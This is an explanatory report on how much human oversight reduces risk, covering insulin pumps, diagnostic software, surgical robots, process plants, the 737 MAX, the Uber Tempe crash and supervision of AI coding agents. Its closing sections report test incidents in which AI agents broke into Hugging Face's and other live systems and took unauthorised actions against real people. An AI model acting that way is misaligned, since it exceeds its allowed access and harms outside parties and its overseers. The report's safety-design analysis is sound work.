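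IMDRF also recommends categorising software before adding risk controls, whereas the IEC class takes controls outside the software into account. If the hospital pump had a high IMDRF category but an IEC class of A, the difference would show how heavily its safety depends on the nurse, much as scoring the payments agent with and without its hold shows the importance of the clerk. But the regulators' description of a device also includes its degree of autonomy, so a manufacturer could easily count the nurse twice, first by describing the pump as supervised and then by treating the nurse as an outside control.

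### An insulin overdose at night

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that adjusts the dose. IMDRF uses this kind of software as an example of software whose output comes late in a patient's care. A later step may reveal an error in an early test, but once this software sets the dose, the next step is the injection.

Suppose a software fault makes the pump give a sleeping woman too much insulin. All the times and probabilities in this example are invented.

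| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The pump delivers the overdose |
| 1:40 | Her blood sugar falls below the alarm threshold and the alarm sounds |
| 1:50 | She wakes |
| 1:55 | She has understood the alarm and eats glucose tablets |
| 2:10 | The tablets take effect |
| 2:40 | Without the tablets, she would have a seizure |

The intervention time is 70 minutes and the time to harm is 100, so she has 30 minutes to spare if she can still think clearly. But she is both the supervisor and the patient, and low blood sugar causes confusion. If she would be too confused to find the tablets by 2:15, she has only 20 minutes to spare. The payments clerk doesn't have this problem, because a wrong payment doesn't affect the clerk's ability to think.

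Most of the time available to intervene passes before the low-glucose alarm sounds. A higher glucose threshold would wake the patient sooner, but also on more nights when nothing is wrong, and she might eventually switch the alarm off. Suspending the pump isn't enough, because the insulin already in her body keeps working for hours, so she still has to eat something.

To rate the risk, suppose such an overdose happens once in 5,000 nights, and one in ten untreated overdoses ends in death or permanent injury. The alarm sounds for 99% of overdoses. When it does, she treats herself in time in 80% of cases, and a partner at home would help in 90% of the rest. If the alarm fails, nobody wakes. The last column uses the sample probability levels in ISO's guidance. The lowest level is anything below one in a million, and each cutoff above that is ten times the one before.

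| Situation | Chance of help in time | Severe harms per million nights | Probability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner at home | 97% | 0.6 | Improbable |
| Alone | 79% | 4.2 | Remote |
| Alarm broken | 0% | 20 | Occasional |

Living alone raises the risk about sevenfold and the rating by one level, even though the device is the same. A broken alarm raises the rating by another level. Severity doesn't change in any of these cases, so a rating based on severity alone would be the same for all of them.

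The levels also depend on the unit of time. Manufacturers can define them per use, per hour or in other ways. Over a year, the woman with a partner has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of severe harm, which is "probable" on the same scale. If she lives alone, the chance is about 1 in 660, which is "frequent". An alarm that stays broken all year makes the risk almost five times as high but can't raise the rating, because "frequent" is already the highest level, as with class C3 for cars.

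If the glucose sensor reads too high, it can cause an overdose and also keep the alarm silent, like the shared temperature sensor in the reactor example. Suppose a quarter of overdoses start this way. The risk for the woman with a partner then rises from 0.6 to 5.4 severe harms per million nights, because the partner also relies on the alarm. For the woman who lives alone, it rises from 4.2 to 8.1. Having a partner at home therefore offers much less protection than the first calculation suggested, and a second sensor for the alarm would probably help more than a louder alarm.

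### Fallbacks, limits and alarms

A *closed-loop* medical device measures something in the body and adjusts treatment without a person in between. Some control insulin delivery, and others control blood pressure or the depth of anaesthesia. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the US regulator's non-binding recommendations on the design, laboratory testing, animal studies and labelling of these devices. According to FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, the earlier draft recommended that manufacturers describe the control algorithm, the sensors, the user interface and safety features such as fallback modes.

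The guidance, as quoted by RegDesk, defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. A fallback mode therefore can't help with a fault the device doesn't detect, such as a sensor that reads slightly too high all night. An insulin pump can usually pause for a while because blood sugar takes time to rise, but a pump that maintains an intensive care patient's blood pressure often can't, because the drug may wear off within minutes. Continuing the last dose and calling a nurse may be safer for that patient, unless that dose was wrong.

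ISO's guidance ranks risk controls by how effective they generally are, with safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For a ventilator whose software might produce too much pressure, the safest design is a blower that is too weak to do so. A pressure valve is a protective measure, and an instruction to use the right hose falls under warnings and training. The blower and the valve work just as well with nobody in the room. But the guidance counts alarms as protective measures too, although an alarm works only if someone hears it and knows what to do. For a device that people can't stop in time, it would make sense to rank alarms below protections that act by themselves.

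A dose limit is one such protection. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the sleeping woman's blood sugar by 2 mmol/L, and a level below 3 is dangerous. If her level is 7 when the fault begins, she can tolerate two extra units even if she doesn't wake up. If it is 5, she can tolerate only one. A fixed limit of two units would protect her on some nights but not on others. A limit of one unit would be safer during a fault, but on ordinary nights it might prevent the pump from treating high blood sugar. Trading firms face the same choice when they set order limits, but they don't have to account for a body that changes from hour to hour.

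For any device with a degree of autonomy, the guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends considering whether users know when to intervene, can interrupt the action, and can choose and carry out the right correction. These questions cover most of the steps in the intervention time but don't include a deadline. Manufacturers also have to verify that their risk controls work, which can include tests with users. A convincing test of the insulin alarm would wake people at night, since people already awake in a laboratory would respond much faster.

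The guidance also warns that one safety measure can undermine another. If a manufacturer locks a pump's controls so that a patient can't change the dose by accident, the lock may also stop a relative from suspending the pump in an emergency. The rating should therefore account for the interventions that a new safeguard prevents.

### Software that makes the diagnosis

The IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, which can apply to a diagnostic program as well as a pump. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

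| Degree | Who can intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not autonomous | The user considers the output before deciding | A program suggests a diagnosis to a doctor |
| Supervised | The user need not approve the output but can step in or stop the device | A nurse watches a pump adjust a drug |
| Conditionally autonomous | The user reviews only certain outputs | A program clears normal scans and refers abnormal ones |
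| Autonomous | Nobody, before the output affects care | A program diagnoses patients and starts their treatment |

The conditional arrangement offers no protection against the error that matters most, a missed disease. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for an eye disease that 500 of them have, and correctly identifies 90% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it. It refers 1,400 people to a specialist, of whom 450 are ill and 950 are healthy. The specialist can correct the 950 false alarms but never sees the 50 ill people whom the program has cleared, so the probability that the specialist will intervene in time for them is zero.

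A random check, like the one on loans, would partly make up for this. If the specialist also looked at 10% of the 8,600 cleared scans, they would see about five of the 50 missed cases, too few to protect individual patients but perhaps enough to reveal that an update has made the program worse. If the disease is slow, the program also has another chance to find what it missed when people return a year later, although it may miss the same patient again for the same reason.

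Manufacturers should therefore rate missed cases and false alarms separately. An overall accuracy of 90% combines false alarms, which a specialist will probably correct, with missed cases, which nobody will look at. Manufacturers can test the program and the specialist together for false alarms, but for missed cases they have to show that the program is good enough by itself.

### Surgical robots

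In surgery, a clinician is normally in the room, but the time to harm can be very short. Suppose a robot's cutting tool is 5 millimetres from a nerve when it starts to drift, and the surgeon needs one second to notice this and stop it. At 10 millimetres a second, the tool reaches the nerve after half a second. At 2 millimetres a second, it takes two and a half seconds, and the surgeon can stop it. The robot is supervised in both cases, but the surgeon controls this fault only if

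*speed < distance to the nerve ÷ intervention time,*

which here means less than 5 millimetres a second. A manufacturer could use this limit in the same way that car engineers use drivers' response times to limit unwanted acceleration. Going slower near a nerve would give the surgeon more time there without slowing down the whole operation.

A surgical robot can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. It isn't autonomous when the surgeon guides every movement. It is supervised when it cuts along a planned path while the surgeon can stop it, and autonomous for any movement that is over before the surgeon can react. A single autonomy level for the whole robot would hide these differences. Manufacturers would do better to rate each task separately, based on its speed, distance and possible injury.

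A software barrier that keeps the tool away from the nerve doesn't depend on the surgeon's reactions, but it does depend on accurate information about where the nerve is. If the patient has moved since the scan, the planned path and the barrier may both be in the wrong place, much as a faulty glucose sensor makes both the dose and the alarm unreliable.

A robot that detects a fault while clamping an artery should probably keep the clamp closed until the surgeon takes over, because letting go could cause severe bleeding. The closed clamp also cuts off blood to the tissue beyond it, so the surgical team needs to know how long the clamp can stay closed and to have practised releasing the robot's grip.

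### When waiting does more harm

The best argument for giving clinicians less control is that waiting for them harms patients. Medical risk rating can account for this harm better than the car industry's method can, because the Bureau of Indian Standards' guidance treats a delayed test result or therapy as a possible hazardous situation. If manufacturers can't practicably reduce a remaining risk any further, they may also weigh it against the medical benefit. When they do, they should consider what happens to patients who would otherwise get no diagnosis or treatment.

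A shortage of specialists can make this argument very strong. Suppose the 10,000 people in the screening example live in a region whose only eye specialist has time to examine 2,000 of them. The specialist recognises 95% of cases and the program recognises 90%. If the specialist examines 2,000 people chosen at random, they find about 95 of the 500 who are ill, while the program finds 450 by screening everyone. If the specialist examines only the 1,400 people whom the program refers, about 428 ill people get a confirmed diagnosis and most of the false alarms disappear. Requiring the specialist to examine everyone would leave most patients unexamined, even though it sounds safer.

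The result is different if there are enough specialists. They would find 475 of the 500 cases, so replacing them with the program would mean 25 more missed cases. This might save a lot of money, but the guidance does not allow manufacturers to weigh medical risks against business advantages. Manufacturers should also consider whether patients could get the same benefit with less risk. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the care patients would actually get without it.

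Delays in renewing prescriptions can also harm patients. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 renewal requests and makes ten errors that would each seriously harm a patient. A doctor who reviews every renewal catches five. But while the requests wait for the doctor, 200 patients run out of their medicine and four of them are seriously harmed. Review prevents five serious harms and causes four, so it is slightly better than no review. If the queue gets longer and 400 patients run out, eight are seriously harmed, and review causes more harm than it prevents.

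The clinic can avoid most of this trade-off by letting the agent issue a week's supply immediately and having the doctor review the full renewal within that week. Patients don't run out of medicine, and the doctor can still stop an error whose harm builds up over several weeks. This doesn't work for a drug that could kill the patient on the first day, so the doctor has to approve those renewals before the patient receives anything. The clinic would have to sort medicines by how quickly a mistake does harm as well as how serious the harm is.

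## Industry: machines, process plants and vehicles

For decades, industrial safety engineers have rated people's ability to escape or stop an accident. In a factory, the person who can avoid the harm is often the one in danger, and may only need to step out of the way.

### Stepping out of a robot's way

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as a door switch that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. For each of these safety functions, designers classify the danger on three factors. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, lists them:

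| Factor | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of injury | S1: slight, normally reversible | S2: serious, normally irreversible, or death |
| Exposure | F1: seldom, or for a short time | F2: frequent to continuous, or for a long time |
| Possibility of avoiding the harm | P1: possible under specific conditions | P2: scarcely possible |

The three classes determine the required performance level, which runs from a (low risk) to e (high risk). These are the results in the standard's risk graph, which Certifico, an Italian publisher of technical documents, reproduces:

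| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and F1 | a | b |
| S1 and F2 | b | c |
| S2 and F1 | c | d |
| S2 and F2 | d | e |

Suppose a worker enters a robot cell several times an hour to clear jams. If the door switch fails, the robot can start moving while he is inside and crush him. The possible injury is serious (S2), and he is exposed to the danger often (F2). In a roomy cell, the arm starts slowly from two metres away, so he can see it coming and step back (P1), and the door switch needs level d. In a cramped cell, he works between the arm and a wall and has nowhere to go (P2), so the switch needs level e. If he enters only once a month, the switch needs level c in the roomy cell and level d in the cramped one.

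Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million operating hours, level d up to one, and level e up to one per ten million. Without an escape route, the door switch therefore has to be ten times as reliable in the cell he enters often, and three times as reliable in the other.

Moving from P1 to P2 always raises the required level by one. This makes ISO 13849 more consistent than the car industry's method, in which some events get no ASIL even after they become harder to control. It also does better than three of the four scoring schemes for AI agents, which left the payments agent in the same tier after it lost its hold. But with only two classes, a worker who could escape nine times out of ten and one who could escape half the time might both count as P1. The method also considers only injuries, so an agent that ruins a million euros' worth of products without endangering anyone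 needs no performance level.

AI control can change the avoidance class even if the cell stays the same. A conventional robot repeats the same movements, so workers learn where the arm will go next. If an AI agent plans a new path for every object, a worker in the roomy cell may step back into the arm's path. An arm moving at 2 metres a second also crosses the two metres in one second, which leaves the worker hardly any time to notice it and move. Designers who classified the cell as P1 before installing the agent should therefore check whether a worker can still get away.

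A protection needs a performance level only if it depends on a control system. A fence that keeps the worker out of the arm's reach doesn't need one, and it works however strangely the agent behaves. For protections that do depend on a control system, the 2023 edition of the standard requires designers to specify what triggers the safety function and how it must react to reach the safe state, according to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a summary from the German accident insurers. A company could usefully specify the same two things for every stop control on an AI agent.

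### What an operator is worth in a process plant

Analysts at process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate an operator's contribution. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply this by the probability that each protective layer fails, working in rough powers of ten.

Suppose an AI agent controls the filling of a solvent tank and starts to overfill it once in ten years. Two layers can prevent a spill. An alarm sounds when the level is too high, and an operator responds by closing a valve. If that doesn't work, an automatic shut-off stops the pump. The analysts assume that the operator fails one time in ten and the shut-off one time in 100. The expected number of spills per year is

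*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,*

or one spill in 10,000 years. If the company removes the operator, the second factor disappears and spills become ten times as frequent, at one in 1,000 years. This is probably the clearest numerical answer in existing engineering practice to what removing human oversight costs.

The company can restore the original figure by adding a second automatic shut-off that fails one time in ten, replacing the existing one with a model that fails one time in 1,000, or making the agent ten times less likely to overfill the tank. These options reduce the calculated risk equally, but some are much easier to prove than others. Engineers could test the extra shut-off 29 times in a few days and, if it never failed, have 95% confidence that it works at least nine times out of ten. Showing with the same confidence that the agent overfills a tank no more than once in 100 years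 would take about 300 years of operation without an overfill, or three years on 100 identical tanks, and any update to the agent could mean starting again.

The operator should be credited with a tenfold risk reduction only if there is enough time, the alarm is clear and the operator has practised the response. The time needed depends on how much the time to harm and the intervention time vary. In the race model, where both vary widely, the average time to harm has to be nine times the average intervention time. If the deadline is fixed and the intervention has five equal steps, a deadline 1.6 times the average intervention time is enough.

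If the alarm sounds 20 minutes before the tank overflows and the operator needs 12 minutes on average, the operator fails about 8% of the time, slightly less often than the analysts assumed. If the plant then doubles its filling rate, the alarm sounds only 10 minutes before the overflow, the operator fails about 60% of the time, and spills rise to about one every 1,700 years. The plant still has the same operator, alarm and written procedure, so someone who only checks that these exist would not notice the difference.

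As in the reactor example, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a stuck level gauge causes half of the overfills, and the alarm uses the same gauge. The alarm doesn't alert the operator to those overfills, so the operator's overall probability of failure is 55%, and a spill occurs about once in 1,800 years. Removing the operator would then make spills only 1.8 times as frequent, because the operator was preventing fewer than half of them. If the automatic shut-off also uses that gauge, neither layer responds to half of the overfills, and a spill occurs about once in 20 years.

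AI agents can introduce new dependencies of this kind. A plant might let the agent that fills the tank also decide which alarms to show the operator. If the agent wrongly concludes that the tank is half empty, it keeps filling and dismisses the high-level alarm as a false reading. An agent that can change the shut-off's settings could also disable it by mistake. Analysts should count the operator and the shut-off as separate layers only if the agent can't affect either of them.

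### The Boeing 737 MAX and the four-second response

In three well-documented accidents, designers relied on people who did not react as the designers had assumed. The first two involved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. False sensor readings activated MCAS shortly after take-off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

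*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for switching off the automatic trim. (Trim adjusts the tail so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling to hold the aircraft level.) Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Partly because of this rating, it could let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

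According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the rating was based partly on Boeing's conclusion that pilots could react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the situation "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

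| Who | Response to MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pilots, as federal guidelines assume | Within 4 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator | More than 10 seconds |
| Lion Air crew on the aircraft's previous flight | Switched off the automatic trim after 3 minutes 40 seconds and landed safely |
| Lion Air crew on the accident flight | Countered more than 20 activations over about six minutes but never switched off the automatic trim |
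| Ethiopian Airlines crew | Began to counter the first activation about 12 seconds after it started, and later switched off the automatic trim with the aircraft still trimmed nose-down |

The pilots' first reactions were not especially slow. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first activation. A test that measured only the time to this first response would have counted it as a pass. Understanding why the nose kept dropping and finding the procedure that would stop it took much longer.

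Boeing's simulator tests had made that step too easy. They moved the aircraft's tail the way MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, the same false reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. The sensor failure both caused the fault and slowed the crews' response to it, much as the stuck gauge both causes the tank to overfill and keeps the alarm from sounding. The tests also covered only the small tail movement of the original design, although Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail about four times as far.

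MCAS also activated again five seconds after the pilots used their trim switches if the sensor still gave a false reading. Even a high success rate is inadequate when a fault keeps repeating. A crew that fully corrects 95% of activations has only a 36% chance of correcting 20 in a row. The same applies to an AI agent that resubmits a payment every time the clerk cancels it. The clerk has to suspend the agent to end the danger, and a realistic test would measure how long she takes to do that.

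The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure and how those alerts would affect the pilots. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for displays that direct them to the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Boeing still relied on such an estimate in its rating when it assumed that the pilots would almost always succeed.

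### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

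| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, the system discards its record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
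| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. During that second, the system could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. But the system didn't alert her until the delay had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Even an alert at the start of the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have come too late, so the design worked only if the operator saw the danger herself.

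An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which the NTSB concludes would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. As a crude estimate, suppose she would have handled every emergency that began while she was watching the road and none that began while she was looking down. She would then have reduced the risk to about a third, not a tenth. The true figure could be better, because a short glance doesn't always matter, or worse, because people watching the road still miss things.

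She had broken Uber's rules, but the company had good reason to expect that some operators would. People are poor at monitoring automation, especially if it rarely fails, and Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The company filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

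Uber had also removed other layers of protection. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car's original braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to test more cars. The remaining operator had to do some of her former colleague's work, and she had nobody next to her who might have objected to the phone.

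Each of these decisions had a technical or commercial reason. Together, they left one distracted person as the main protection against a system that was still in development and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, stopped suppressing emergency braking and limited the cars to 25 mph. According to Uber's own simulation, its updated software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

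### What carries over to AI agents

None of these three accidents involved a modern AI agent. MCAS followed a few fixed rules, and Uber's system could only drive. The people in charge had seconds to react, while the operator of a process plant may have minutes or hours. Reaction speed matters less in a plant, but noticing a problem may be harder. A pilot can feel the nose drop, but if an agent slowly changes a chemical recipe, all the readings may look normal. Three accidents also can't establish how often people fail, because investigations like the one in Tempe examine crashes and leave out the drives on which an operator took over in time.

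The designers' mistake does carry over. They justified weaker automatic protection by assuming that a person would intervene, which made the person's failure much more dangerous. A company could easily do the same with an AI agent. For example, it might put off installing an automatic shut-off because an operator is watching, then give the operator three more agents to watch because nothing has gone wrong so far. To avoid this, it could test its operators on a full failure scenario, including any misleading alarms, before relying on them, and test them again whenever it gives them more to do.

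### Simple safety systems around AI controllers

A common way to use AI in a machine or plant is to let it control normal operation, with a much simpler, separate safety system that can override it. The AI may be too complex to analyse fully, but the safety system monitors a few measurements and acts when one reaches a limit, so engineers can assess that system with established methods such as performance levels or the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508.

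The limit has to leave enough time to reach a safe state. For a robot arm moving towards a worker, the safety system has to trigger a stop while

*distance to the worker > v × t + v² / (2b),*

where *v* is the arm's speed, *t* the system's reaction time and *b* the arm's braking rate. An arm moving at 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 0.6 metres to stop. At 1 metre a second, it needs only 0.2 metres. This is the familiar comparison between intervention time and time to harm, with a machine in the person's place. The worker's reactions don't appear in it, and neither does the AI's reason for moving the arm.

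Such a safety system protects only against dangers it measures. A level switch on the solvent tank prevents an overfill but doesn't stop an agent from pumping in the wrong solvent. The safety system also needs its own sensors, and the agent must not be able to change its settings. Stopping must also be safe, and it may not be for a reactor that overheats without constant cooling.

An agent can also wear down a good safety system by relying on it. If developers train the agent to maximise output, it may learn to run the robot or the tank as close to the limit as possible, so the safety system has to act much more often. The plant should count how often the safety system acts and investigate long before such activations become routine.

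The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, combines limits on the machine with human supervision. Control systems that learn or change their own behaviour must not make a machine go beyond its defined task and movement space. For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors, a supervisor must be able to receive information remotely and stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if this supervisory function is inactive.

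The last requirement would rule out a tractor that keeps ploughing after it loses its connection to the supervisor. But the regulation does not appear to set a maximum response time. If the tractor moves at 3 metres a second and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to stop it, it travels 30 metres before it stops. The supervisor can correct a tractor drifting slowly into the wrong field, but protecting a person 10 metres in front of it requires sensors and brakes that act automatically.

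Government agencies also recommend using both people and automatic protection. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to plan for a safe fallback if the AI fails. An agent that adjusts a pump once a second acts too often for a person to approve every action, but the operator could approve changes to the limits within which the agent works, such as the maximum filling rate. These changes are rare enough for the operator to check properly, and doubling the filling rate was enough to make a reliable operator fail more often than not.

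## What records of AI agents show about stopping them in time

AI agents now do enough ordinary work for researchers to measure how closely people supervise them. Most of the data comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Records of agents that people had to stop are much rarer, and nearly all come from tests.

### How users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

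Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop checking each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

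This is plausible, but a high interruption rate doesn't mean that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. Estimating *c*, the probability that a person intervenes in time, would require knowing how many harmful actions users let through, which Anthropic doesn't report.

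*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected after about 46%, for example by correcting the agent's work or reporting a failure. Objections were therefore about ten times as common after the agent had finished a turn as while it was working. Objecting afterward is usually good enough for code, because a developer can discard a bad edit, but if users oversaw a payments agent this way, most of their objections would come after it had sent the money.

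Turn lengths may explain part of this. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in Baumann and colleagues' data and about 45 seconds in Anthropic's, which leaves little time to read what the agent is doing. The longest 0.1% of turns in Anthropic's data lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

The two datasets differ on how often the agent stops by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Both results may be correct, since the samples cover different users and periods, but a company shouldn't rely on an agent to ask for help when needed.

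Anthropic also used its Claude model to classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its technology. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, has a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The real chance is unknown because Anthropic could not link its customers' actions into sessions.

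### When approval becomes a habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate isn't necessarily a problem, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study in which one permission request per session was for a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The radiologists in the mammography experiment did better than the testers when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Developers might be more careful with their own code, since the testers were working in an artificial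 environment and had little to lose. Those conditions don't explain the decline over a session as easily, because they applied to all the testers.

Anthropic compared the testers with an automatic reviewer called auto mode, which checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

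Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so users no longer approve most actions. In this experiment, removing the human reviewer would have raised the number of missed commands only from 110 to 116, while removing auto mode and keeping the human would have raised it to 910. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether, which removes the human approver without necessarily adding an automatic one.

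Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose different modes may do different work, and a language model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to its figures, people review better when they haven't just approved 50 routine requests.

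### Stop controls and the people who build them

Outside coding, more is known about which controls products have than about how people use them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four can act autonomously but have no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Someone who suspects one agent is faulty then has to decide whether to halt the others too, which could easily delay the decision.

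Other products make it hard to notice a fault or step in before the task is finished. Twelve of the 30 agents either offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give users no easy way to intervene once a task has started. The index doesn't record how long the stop controls take to work.

Documentation can also differ from what users experience. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined ChatGPT's agent mode around June 2026, found no way to set permissions for its remote browser or to approve or deny its actions. OpenAI may have changed the product in the meantime. The paper also found that old sessions of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, keep the permissions the user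 granted, so someone who reopens one may wrongly expect to be asked for permission again.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about the agents they were building. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product. The developers prioritized risks to the product's success, such as poor performance, failures in live use and low adoption, over wider harms such as job losses. They were more reluctant to adopt safeguards that made the product less valuable or delayed its release.

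A supervisor who can stop a bad action helps prevent failures in live use, but waiting for approval makes an agent slower and less autonomous. The developers had no reliable way to tell whether their safeguards worked, so they could see the delays and lost autonomy more easily than the benefits of oversight. One feared that the agent could violate its rules, so that the constraints "are not really constraints". All 35 developers worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board, and smaller firms may well do less.

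### Incidents by date

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards when they gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

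Later that month, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

The table gives the known dates for these incidents and for two others from Bouke's audit of incident reports. The Hugging Face dates come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. All dates are in 2026 except those for the deleted database.

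| Incident | Setting | Fault begins | Someone notices | Action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's live systems | Test | 11 July | By 13 July | 13 July, when Hugging Face cuts off access |
| The same agents in OpenAI's own systems | Test | By 9 July | 19 July | OpenAI starts revoking credentials on 19 July |
| AISI's test runs | Test | 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour |
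| An OpenAI agent on an Australian government statistics portal | Test | 18 June | 11 August | Not given in the audit |
| Deleted production database | Ordinary use | July 2025 | Not given in the audit | Not given in the audit |

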